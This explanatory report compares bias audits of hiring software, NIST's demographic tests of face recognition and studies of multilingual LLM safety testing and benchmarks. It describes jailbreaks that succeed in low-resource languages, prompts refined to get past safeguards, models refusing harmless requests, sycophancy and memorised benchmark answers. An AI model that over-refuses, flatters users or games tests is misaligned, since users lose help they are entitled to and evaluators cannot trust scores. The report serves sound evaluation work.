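For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

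These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Under DCWP's rule, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters give a CV-ranking score no more weight than an interview doesn't have to commission an audit, and outsiders can't see how much weight the recruiters actually give the score.

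An employer with no audit on its website may therefore be using no such tool, using one in a way the law doesn't cover, or ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Eighteen audits would mean 90% compliance if the law covered 20 of the 391 employers, but 9% if it covered 200.

An employer may also have commissioned an audit and withheld it because the result was unfavorable. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers reasoned that lawyers may consider it safer to break Local Law 144 than to publish evidence that could be used in a discrimination suit. If so, the published audits overrepresent favorable results. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that a crowd-sourced tracker had found audits from 25 companies by September 2024, two of which had later taken theirs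 down.

The city did little to find violations of the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), DCWP had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state auditors found 17 possible violations among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in that period. Only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to report a problem reached the right place. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the audit's conclusion that enforcement was "ineffective".

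Relying on complaints was unlikely to work anyway. Rejected applicants often don't know that software screened them, especially when the employer has skipped the notice, so they have no reason to complain. Speakers of a poorly tested language would face a similar problem with an AI model, because they might notice a bad answer without knowing that English speakers get a better one.

DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (New York City Council, 2026), which orders a study of how these tools affect employees. New York requires employers to measure discriminatory outcomes. Illinois instead forbids employers to use AI in a discriminatory way and requires them to give notice when they use it, under amendments in force since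 January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

### How NIST tests face recognition

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. If the similarity score reaches a set threshold, the software treats the photographs as showing the same person. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of two photographs of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches.

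The two mistakes harm different people. After a false non-match, a traveller may have to try the passport gate again. A false match can let an impostor through the gate, or make an innocent person a suspect when police search a database. By March 2026, journalists and others had documented at least nine wrongful arrests tied to face recognition in the United States, mostly of Black people. Police errors, such as relying on blurry images, contributed to many of them.

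For its first large demographic study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were US police mugshots, visa photos, photos from applications for immigration benefits, and photos taken at border crossings. The mugshot records included race. For the other photographs, NIST used country of birth instead, limited to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

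False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On the application photos, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had higher rates than men, and children and old people had higher rates than middle-aged adults. False non-match rates differed much less, usually by a factor of less than three, and depended heavily on the quality of the photographs.

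The pattern varied by algorithm. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces in the training data affect error rates. A few highly accurate algorithms for searching databases had no detectable gap in false matches between demographic groups. Buyers therefore needed test results for the specific algorithm they were considering.

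Grother and colleagues also criticised how academic papers reported group differences. Nearly all real systems use one threshold for everyone, but many papers set a separate threshold for each group to equalise false match rates, then compared only false non-matches. This hid the gap in false matches, which was the larger of the two. A safety test for AI models could similarly hide a gap between languages if it measured harmful answers but not over-refusal, or the reverse.

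### The latest results

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, lists results for each algorithm by region of birth, age and sex. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that, among the ten best algorithms in these results, the false match rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35.

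The most accurate algorithm produced 358 times as many false matches for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. This ratio may overstate the difference, because it compares the worst of 50 groups with the best, and chance tends to exaggerate such extremes. Mislabelled photographs can also create apparent false matches, and they may be more common in some countries' records than in others. But the broad pattern appears in many algorithms. In *Face Recognition*, a talk given in June 2026, Grother (2026) reported that a 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics had a false match rate of about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65 and 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35.

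These gaps matter most when software compares each face with a long list. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks visitors against 500 known cheats. With a false match rate of one in a million, an innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of triggering an alarm. For visitors from a group whose rate is 100 times higher, the chance would be about 1 in 20 if everyone on the list also belonged to that group. With 10,000 visitors a day, the casino would have about 5 false alarms daily at the lower rate and nearly 500 at the higher one.

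### Did public testing reduce the gaps?

Face recognition has become much more accurate since 2019. On one of NIST's tests of high-quality photographs, the best false non-match rate fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025, to about 1 in 800. Public demographic testing probably contributed little to this improvement. NIST has found that errors have halved roughly every two years for decades, so the trend began long before the 2019 report. Better neural networks and more training data are more likely causes.

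Greater overall accuracy doesn't automatically close the gap in false matches between groups. For its demographic table, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is about 1 in 33,000. At that setting, a better algorithm makes fewer false non-matches, but it can still concentrate its false matches in the same groups. Narrower ratios between groups are therefore a better sign than overall accuracy that developers have worked on the problem.

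Some developers narrowed the gaps between demographic groups. The Federation of American Scientists looked at eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions of their software and ranked among the best. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing reduced the gaps by region, sex and age. SenseTime's gaps grew, and the other four companies had mixed results. Brendan Klare, chief scientist at a leading face recognition company, told the Federation that NIST's tests had helped his company find and reduce differences between racial groups. He also said that in practice the company sees gaps of only about 1.5 times. Companies could also use the public results in advertising. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* describes Idemia promoting its near-identical false match rates across groups.

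This is reasonable evidence that public testing helped some developers, though all eight companies took part, so there is no untested group to compare them with. Researchers outside NIST can also put pressure on developers. In 2018 independent researchers showed that Microsoft's software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph did much worse on Black women than on white men, and Microsoft quickly improved it by balancing its training data. Publicity is not always enough, since NIST also published SenseTime's figures and the company's gaps still grew.

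### Audits compared with central testing

| | New York bias audits | NIST tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Covered employers, who judge whether they are covered | Developers who volunteer |
| Who chooses the data | Employers and software vendors supply records of real applicants | NIST uses the same government photographs for every algorithm in a test |
| Who runs the test | An auditor hired for the purpose | NIST, free of charge |
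| What it measures | How often each group advances | How often the software is wrong about each group |
| Can buyers compare products? | Rarely | Yes |
| What follows from a bad result | No duty to change anything | No penalty, but buyers can see it |

New York bars anyone who helped develop the tool, or who has a financial stake in the employer or vendor, from auditing it. But auditors still depend on clients for work, and they have some discretion over what to test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't specify whether to test the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. If one product has an impact ratio of 0.9 and another has 0.8, the difference may therefore reflect different methods or different applicants.

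Vendors can also pool data from many employers, and an employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The combined figure could look fair even if the tool performs badly at one company.

NIST avoids these problems by running every algorithm on the same photographs and keeping them private, so developers can't tune their software to the test. AI evaluators worry about the same problem, which they call contamination, when test questions appear in a model's training data. NIST also knows whether two photographs show the same person, apart from occasional labelling errors, so it can count each algorithm's mistakes directly.

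The weakness of central testing is that it may not reflect real use. NIST's demographic tests use fairly good photographs, while police often search with poor stills from security cameras. Nobody has a large collection of such stills with reliable records of who appears in them. Even switching from mugshots to pictures from an airport-style kiosk can raise the best algorithm's false non-match rate from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 30. New York's audits of hiring software, by contrast, use data from real applicants where enough records exist. Grother and colleagues recommended that organisations also test their chosen algorithm on their own images.

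NIST doesn't certify software or decide who may sell it. The best-known penalty came from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. In 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. The chain had not properly tested its system, which produced thousands of false matches and was more error-prone in stores that mainly served Black and Asian communities. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the government pressure developers to take part in public tests by buying only from those that do.

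A frontier model's system card is more like a New York audit than a NIST test, because the developer chooses the prompts, the languages and usually the graders. A public institute could instead give every model the same private prompts in each language. This would be harder than testing face recognition, because reasonable graders can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. The prompts would also be harder to keep secret, because face recognition developers give NIST their software, whereas an institute that tests a model through the developer's service reveals its prompts to the developer. A law requiring such tests would need to define the covered models by something outsiders can check, such as the number of users. Otherwise, developers could exempt themselves, as New York's employers can.

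## Whether safety behaviour differs between languages

In 2023 researchers found it far easier to get harmful answers from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in low-resource languages than in English. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic show almost no such gap on a comparable test, but some models that anyone can download still show a large one. In one 2026 study, most models gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English. These results look contradictory mainly because the studies differed in which models they tested, how the requests were written and what counted as safe.

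### How far the gap has closed

In late 2023, Yong and colleagues reported a 79% success rate in getting harmful answers from GPT-4 in low-resource languages. Gaikwad compares this with Llama 3.1 8B, which gave unsafe answers to 9.3% of requests in five languages other than English, and considers the drop consistent with two more years of safety training. The comparison is loose because the studies used different models and requests.

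Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *ROK-FORTRESS* by giving 13 newer models the same harmful requests from MultiJail, a 2023 test set. They collected 81,900 pairs of requests and answers in ten languages. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer (the unsafe-response rate) was 24.5% in three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% in four high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese). The table shows how much higher each model's rate was in the low-resource languages.

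| Model | Can anyone download it? | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | No | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | No | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | No | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | No | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | No | +2.8 |
| Qwen 3 | Yes | −1.5 |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | −1.5 |
| Llama 4 | Yes | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Yes | −0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | Yes | +0.7 |
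| Mistral Large 3 | Yes | +8.8 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | Yes | +9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | +17.4 |

Lee and colleagues write that the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all within one point, but their own figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8. The last three models in the table account for the whole average difference, since the gaps of the other ten average about −0.2 points. All three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Size alone doesn't explain their gaps, because Mistral Large 3 is very large and the small Gemma 2 9B has hardly any gap.

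Llama 3.1 8B, which has the largest gap, is also the model Gaikwad tested, so the two studies agree about this model. They conflict only if someone generalises from a small open-weight model to frontier models, or the reverse.

The near-zero gaps are encouraging but not conclusive. MultiJail has been public since 2023, so some developers may have trained their models on it. The study's significance tests are also hard to trust. In them, Qwen's gap of 1.5 points is statistically significant but Llama's gap of 17.4 is not, although chance would almost never produce a gap that large with thousands of answers per model. A small gap also doesn't mean a model is safe, because a model that gives harmful answers equally often in every language has a gap of zero.

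How often a model gives unsafe answers can depend more on the model than on the language. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave ten models 500 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health in each of 12 South Asian languages. Across all the languages, 1.0% of answers from xAI's Grok-3 were unsafe, compared with 20.7% from GPT-4o Mini and 49.5% from Qwen 1.5, a small older model. A regulator would therefore need results for each model to know which developers needed to fix a problem in Odia or Punjabi, for example.

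### How testers write the requests

A Korean request can differ from an English one in the country it concerns as well as in its language. Lee and colleagues separated these effects in their main experiment, which used 1,235 harmful requests about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive military or infrastructure information. For each of the 670 requests that mentioned particular places or institutions, they made English and Korean versions with an American setting and both again with a Korean setting. Native Korean speakers translated the requests and replaced American institutions with comparable Korean ones. The other 565 requests mentioned nothing local, so each had only an English and a Korean version.

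Each request came with up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful details in the answer, weighted from 1 to 3 by severity. Three AI models decided each question by majority vote. An answer's score is the weighted share of "yes" verdicts on a scale from 0 to 100, and a refusal scores 0. For example, if the questions have weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer that contains only the most severe detail scores 3/6, or 50.

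Across 14 models, switching from English to Korean lowered the average score by about 10 points, and moving the setting from the United States to Korea lowered it by about 4. On requests with no local references, every model except Qwen 3 and Gemini 3 Pro scored lower in Korean. Mistral Large 3 improved the most, by 28 points, even though it had done much worse in low-resource languages on MultiJail.

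The way the requests were written explains much of this. Expert testers had refined many of them in English until they got past the safeguards of mostly American models. Wording that works in English may not work once translated. To check, the researchers shortened each request to one or two plain sentences. The models then complied with only 9.6% of requests on average, and the difference between English and Korean shrank to about 0.9 points.

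That small average combines two opposite results. The five closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points, while the five open-weight models from outside Korea complied more often, by 6.0 points. A tester who only translated the elaborate English requests would have concluded that these open-weight models were safer in Korean, when plain requests showed the opposite. Testers therefore need plain requests as well as some originally written in the target language.

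Korean also has far more digital text than Swahili or Yoruba, so good results in Korean are weak evidence about those languages. Even for Korean, the evidence is mixed. Lee and colleagues cite CAGE, another 2026 study, in which requests adapted to Korean culture produced harmful answers more often than direct translations did. CAGE used AI-written requests and covered a broader range of harms, which may explain the difference between the two studies' results.

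Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, made a much wider comparison of translated prompts with localised ones, which also change details such as institutions and events to fit the local culture. For their MSafeTemp dataset, they used AI models to translate and localise 200 harmful English requests into up to 60 languages. They also made harmless requests with similar wording. The first three columns of figures give unsafe-response rates, and the last gives the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

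| Open-weight model | Original English | Translated | Localised | Harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
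| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |

GPT-OSS and Olmo both had perfect scores in English, so an English-only test would have ranked them equal. In translation, Olmo gave harmful answers to about one request in seven and GPT-OSS to almost none. Llama, by contrast, did worst in English. The translated requests also varied the harmful terms, so the table doesn't fully isolate the effect of language, but the English results are a poor guide to results in the other languages.

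For most of these models, localised requests produced fewer harmful answers than machine-translated ones. Gaikwad had expected the opposite, which would have meant that tests using machine translation understate the problem. The localised requests also exposed different failures. When Neuwinger and colleagues changed only whether the harmful term was local or generic, the two versions drew harmful answers about equally often. But of the requests that drew a harmful answer in at least one version, only 40% to 45% did so in both.

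Some of that mismatch probably has nothing to do with culture. The researchers also found that swapping one generic harmful term for another often changed the outcome, and that testing a single version of each request missed about half of the vulnerable ones. Localised prompts are therefore useful because they broaden a test, not because they make it harder. Local testers can broaden it further by looking for harms missing from the original list. The Frontier Model Forum cites a challenge organised by a Singapore government agency, in which more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries got models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes.

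### Refusing more of everything

A model can lower its unsafe-response rate in a language by refusing more requests of every kind. Lee and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and counted refusals of both.

| Version | Closed models: harmful | Closed models: harmless | Open-weight models: harmful | Open-weight models: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, original setting | 61.2% | 7.0% | 23.2% | 4.6% |
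| English, Korean setting | 63.7% | 10.9% | 25.4% | 6.7% |
| Korean, original setting | 65.9% | 11.3% | 26.5% | 5.9% |
| Korean, Korean setting | 68.2% | 14.7% | 29.2% | 7.9% |

From the first row to the last, the closed models' refusal rate rose by 7.0 percentage points for harmful requests and 7.7 for harmless ones, so by this measure the models were no better at telling the two apart. A Korean user asking a harmless question about a Korean institution was about twice as likely to be refused as an American asking the equivalent question in English. Testers wrote the harmless requests to sound similar to harmful ones, so refusals would be rarer in everyday use.

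Extra refusals don't account for the whole Korean result. With refusals excluded, 12 of the 14 models still gave less harmful answers in Korean.

How often models refuse harmless prompts varies widely by model and language. In Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's study, models refused roughly 4% to 9% of plainly harmless prompts, but Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi. The refusal rate for GPT-OSS, a much newer model, was also high in the MSafeTemp test, at 31.8%. That figure may overestimate wrongful refusals. Safety experts fluent in the languages agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones, so some of the refusals were probably reasonable.

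Neuwinger and colleagues also showed that training a model to give fewer unsafe answers can easily make it refuse more harmless requests. Training Olmo 3 7B on their multilingual data cut its rate of unsafe answers from 21.5% to 4.3% but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 2.7% to 28.4%. A second round of training, which taught the model to prefer the better of two answers, lowered these rates to 2.9% and 19.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same two rounds cut unsafe answers from 15.9% to 2.0% and raised refusals of harmless requests only slightly, from 4.5% to 5.3%, but the model's score on a maths test fell from 84.0% to 68.5%.

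A performance floor that limited only harmful answers would reward a developer for the first version of Olmo, so a sensible floor would also limit over-refusal in each language. The training results suggest that developers could meet such a floor without collecting data in every language, since safety improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data.

### When a model barely knows the language

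Weak language ability can make a model look safe. Gaikwad originally included 25 requests for copyrighted text. Llama reproduced English song lyrics when asked, but it could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. Counting those failures as good behaviour would have made the model look safer in Yoruba, so Gaikwad left these requests out of the results. The same problem is harder to spot when a model gives a vague or garbled answer to a dangerous question. A good safety result can also stop being valid once a developer improves the model's Yoruba, because the model may then be able to give harmful help that it could not give before.

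Poor ability in a language can also make a model less safe, if it understands a request well enough to answer but not well enough to recognise the danger. In Gaikwad's experiment, Llama gave unsafe answers to 24 of 125 non-English requests that came with a passage of supporting text (19%), compared with 11 of 250 short non-English requests (4%).

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for a cause inside small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In English, harmful and harmless requests produce clearly different patterns of internal activity, and earlier research links this difference to refusal. In Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, the difference was less than 10% as large as in English for almost every model. The exception was a Llama model in Swahili, at about 27%. This is a plausible explanation for some of the failures,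 but the internal patterns may not predict how a model answers. The Llama model that Gaikwad tested, which was about the same size, gave as many unsafe answers in Swahili as in any other language.

A model can also behave unsafely without a dangerous request, by agreeing with a user who is wrong. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models in 38 languages for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's opinion whether or not it is true or safe. For each prompt, the researchers supplied one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or declined, then checked which reply the model assigned a higher probability.

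All six models favoured agreement much more often in five languages with very little training data, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in languages with plenty of it. The difference ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, an Indian model. The difference was about as large for dangerous subjects as for neutral ones. For Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, it was 19.8 points on subjects such as illegal activities and 18.2 on subjects such as entertainment.

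Sarvam-M and Google's Gemma 3 12B had almost no gap in a middle group of languages that included Hindi and Tamil. Shah and colleagues attribute this to training aimed at those languages. Both models still did badly in the group that included Khmer. These results fit less well with Neuwinger and colleagues' finding that safety training carries over to new languages, although the two teams measured different behaviour.

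Having the model choose between fixed replies avoids the need to grade garbled text, but it doesn't show what the model would write. A model that barely understands Khmer might choose the agreeing reply just because it repeats words from the prompt. The results are good evidence that these models behave less reliably in such languages, but weaker evidence that users of those languages would receive flattering or dangerous advice.

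### Counting and grading the answers

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that a model's answers to all 12 versions of a prompt received the same safety label only 12.8% of the time, and they conclude that safety judgments diverge in nearly 90% of cases. But requiring all 12 labels to match is a very strict test. If each version independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time (0.84¹² ≈ 0.12).

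The labels can also differ when the answers are about equally safe. An automated judge sorted the answers into "safe", "unsafe", "refusal" and "ambiguous". If a model answered a harmless question in Hindi and refused it in Tamil, the two labels would not match, though neither answer would be dangerous. The guidelines for human graders also listed an appropriate refusal under "safe", despite having a separate label for refusals. A less strict measure is more informative. Of the prompts labelled harmful in English, 63.3% were also labelled harmful in most of the other languages. That is still a substantial inconsistency, but much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

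Mistakes by AI judges add to the apparent differences between languages. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to measure how well two graders agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's judge, GPT-4o, had a kappa of 0.64 with human graders on a sample of 3,000 answers. In Lee and colleagues' study, the kappa between two human graders was 0.87. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.80 with the humans on the original English requests but only 0.65 on the Korean translations, and 13 of the 14 AI judges did worse on the translations. Claude Opus 4.5 also declined to grade about a fifth of the answers, so Lee and colleagues left it off their final panel.

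If a judge makes more mistakes in one language, a difference between languages may come from the judge instead of the model. Lee and colleagues checked for this by having people grade a sample of answers from five models. All five still had lower scores in Korean, although the difference was statistically significant for only two. Grading errors probably don't explain the Korean result, but they make its exact size uncertain. Gaikwad's labels are more vulnerable to this problem because they were not checked.

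People also checked an automated judge's work in the public institutes' joint exercise that Vij and colleagues describe. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B on more than 6,000 translated prompts. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. The prompts concerned violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, privacy and attempts to get around safeguards.

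Splitting 6,000 prompts evenly by language and type of harm would leave only about 120 for each combination. With that many, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two languages on one type of harm only if their safe rates were about as far apart as 90% and 77%. It could miss smaller gaps that may matter to users.

Speakers of a language may also have little control over how others test models in that language. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes Kenya's part in the exercise as "extractive collaboration". Kenyan annotators graded and analysed the Swahili answers, while Singapore ran the models, built the scoring tools and led the overall analysis. The participating institutes discussed the categories of harm, but Kenya did not choose the models or define the measures.

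The institutes changed their grading method for a later exercise on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), they used two automated judges instead of one to better gauge how reliable the judges were. They also translated the judges' instructions into each language to see whether that changed the verdicts. People again checked the results.

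## Whether multilingual benchmarks measure what they claim

Developers usually cite benchmark scores to support claims about a model's abilities in languages other than English. These scores can mislead because much of the test material is translated from English and most languages have only a narrow range of tests. In an audit published in October 2026, Uppadhyay and colleagues found that these weaknesses are widespread and that more than a third of recent model releases reported no multilingual test.

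### What the audit counted

Uppadhyay and colleagues gathered their 51 benchmarks from published papers, leaderboards and community collections. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each benchmark's paper and recorded which languages and tasks the benchmark covered, whether its makers had translated it, and whether native speakers had labelled it. The model also had to supply a supporting passage for its main judgments, and people then checked the records. Many benchmarks reuse older datasets, so the researchers counted each pairing of a dataset with a language only once, which left 242 datasets in 219 languages.

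The audit's 51 benchmarks are a small selection. A 2025 survey by Minghao Wu and colleagues covered more than 2,000 multilingual benchmarks, so a language that looks neglected in the audit may have tests elsewhere.

According to the audit's main figure, 36% of the languages appear in only one dataset. But the paper also gives the number of such languages as 48, which would be 22% of the 219 languages, so the exact share is uncertain. Nobody can check a result in those languages against a second dataset from the same collection.

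About 65% of the languages covered fall into the two lowest of six classes for available data, but those languages have a much narrower range of tests. The 10 best-served languages have tests for a median of 14 of the 15 kinds of task the researchers distinguished, while the 160 low-resource languages typically have tests for one to three. In the lowest class, more than half of the entries test translation or simple classification, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative, and about 1% test safety. A high score in one of these languages may show only that the model can translate short sentences.

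When each language in a dataset is counted separately, 56% of the dataset-language pairs use material translated from English, 36% use material written in the language itself, and the rest use partly adapted material. When each dataset is counted once, only 35% are translations and 53% are original. A translated dataset therefore covers, on average, more than twice as many languages as an original one, so translation accounts for much of the apparent breadth of multilingual testing.

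### Errors in translation

Translators can introduce mistakes, and AI translators may also refuse to translate the requests that a safety test needs most. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) used AI models to translate seven English test sets into 11 languages. Two of the sets required 6,820 translations, of which 978 (14%) failed the first automatic checks. Repeated attempts fixed all but four. In an earlier trial, some outputs looked like refusals, while others had formatting errors or left out parts of a conversation.

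Many testers would have dropped the requests that failed to translate, which can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a translator refuses the 15 most dangerous of 100 requests. The model under test would have given harmful answers to 9 of those 15 and to 6 of the other 85. Its true rate of harmful answers is 15%, but the testers would measure 6 out of 85, or about 7%.

Other errors are harder to notice. Al Sahili and colleagues found that 1.2% of the items they audited had passed the format checks but were still in English. A "Bengali" score on those items would measure how well the model handles English. A second AI model judged that 99.6% of the translations it assessed had kept the original meaning. That is reassuring, but an AI judge could miss the same nuances that an AI translator misses.

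Human reviewers tend to change many of the machine translations used in benchmarks. For *Global MMLU*, a 42-language version of a widely used knowledge test, professionals reviewed machine translations in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish and edited 38.5% of them. Some edits only made the text more fluent, so the figure isn't an error rate. But all four languages have plenty of digital text, and machine translation is generally worse in languages with little.

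### Questions about America

Even a perfect translation can test the wrong knowledge. The original MMLU is a set of English multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including US history and US law. One subject requires judging actions by US moral standards, and a Swahili translation of those questions would still test how well a model knows those standards.

In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) measured how many MMLU questions require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. At least three people reviewed each of 2,850 questions, 50 from each subject, and the reviewers judged that 28% required such knowledge. Of the questions that required knowledge of a region, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Nearly three-quarters of the questions about Western culture required knowledge of the United States.

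The researchers then ranked 14 models in each language, once on the whole sample, once on the questions that depend on culture, and once on those that don't. The table shows how far the rankings on each subset differed from the rankings on the whole sample, averaged across languages.

| Subset | Questions | Models that changed rank | Total places moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't depend on culture | 2,058 | 3.4 of 14 | 3.7 |
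| Depends on culture | 792 | 5.7 of 14 | 7.3 |

The culture-dependent questions changed the models' rankings more, but most models that changed rank moved only a place or two. The changes were bigger in some languages. In Ukrainian, 13 of the 14 models changed rank, and in Malagasy one moved five places.

Culture is only part of the explanation. The questions that don't depend on culture make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall ranking. The subsets also cover different subjects. Humanities make up 56% of the culture-dependent questions and 10% of the others, while science and mathematics together make up 3% of the culture-dependent questions and 45% of the others. A model that is weak in mathematics could therefore rank higher on the culture-dependent questions without knowing more about Western culture than other models do.

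The 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so their rankings are out of date. But the questions haven't changed, and a developer that reports one average for the whole test is still partly measuring knowledge of the United States. Singh and colleagues recommend reporting the two subsets separately, which would take developers almost no extra work because the labels are public.

### Leaked questions

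Contamination can pass from one language to another. If a model's training data contained an English maths problem and its answer, the model may reproduce that answer when given the problem in Hausa, without solving it. Its Hausa score would then overstate its ability to do maths in Hausa, even if the Hausa version never appeared online.

To look for contamination, Uppadhyay and colleagues had an AI model write nine paraphrases of each question in nine benchmarks. A model that has memorised the test should do better on the original questions than on the paraphrases, while one that has learned the subject should do about equally well on both. They tested seven models and counted the combinations of model and language that showed signs of contamination.

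| Benchmark | Released | Combinations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (recognising paraphrases) | 2019 | 67.9% |
| FLORES (translation) | 2021 | 1.2% |
| MGSM (maths) | 2022 | 45.5% |
| AfriMGSM (maths, mainly African languages) | 2024 | 21.0% |
| MILU (knowledge, Indian languages) | 2024 | 0.0% |
| Global MMLU (knowledge) | 2024 | 1.7% |

The check would flag about 5% of clean combinations by chance, so the rates for MILU and Global MMLU are no cause for concern. Older benchmarks generally did worse, but the result for FLORES depends heavily on the method. Earlier studies, using overlapping text and similar signs, had found that all seven models they tested were contaminated with it.

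In a second check, each model had to pick the original question from a set that included slightly altered copies, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For AfriMGSM, the models succeeded 45.7% of the time in English and 15.3% in the other languages. This is what one would expect if only the English questions had leaked. A model that has memorized the English answers could still benefit in the other languages.

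The low figure may also reflect a weak check. In Amharic, the altered copies differed from the originals by only 5.8%, so even a model that had seen the question would struggle to pick out the original. The models' answers also depended on the name given to the test, and changing only that name shifted one model's success rate by 23 percentage points. All seven models are fairly small and can be downloaded by anyone, so these results don't show whether the latest frontier models have memorised these tests.

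### Unreliable graders

Some benchmarks use software to compare each answer with a reference answer. This works poorly in languages whose words take many forms or have no standard spelling, because a correct answer may not match the reference. Many developers now use an AI judge instead, but judges also make more mistakes in some languages, as Lee and colleagues found with Korean translations.

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) reports that an AI judge agreed with people on only 69.4% of the Hausa answers in the TukaBench benchmark. Errors on that scale could create a large apparent difference between languages where none exists. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are harmful in both English and Hausa, and the judge mislabels harmful and harmless answers equally often, 5% of the time in English and 30% of the time in Hausa. The judge would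 label 9.5% of the English answers and 32% of the Hausa answers as harmful, and most of those Hausa answers would actually be harmless.

### Safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French

Onuoha and colleagues examined 20 safety datasets described as covering at least one of Hausa, Swahili and French. They assessed each language separately, which gave them seven Hausa subsets, ten Swahili and eight French. For each subset, they compared the dataset's general description with the methods and language-specific figures reported in its paper and, where possible, with the published files.

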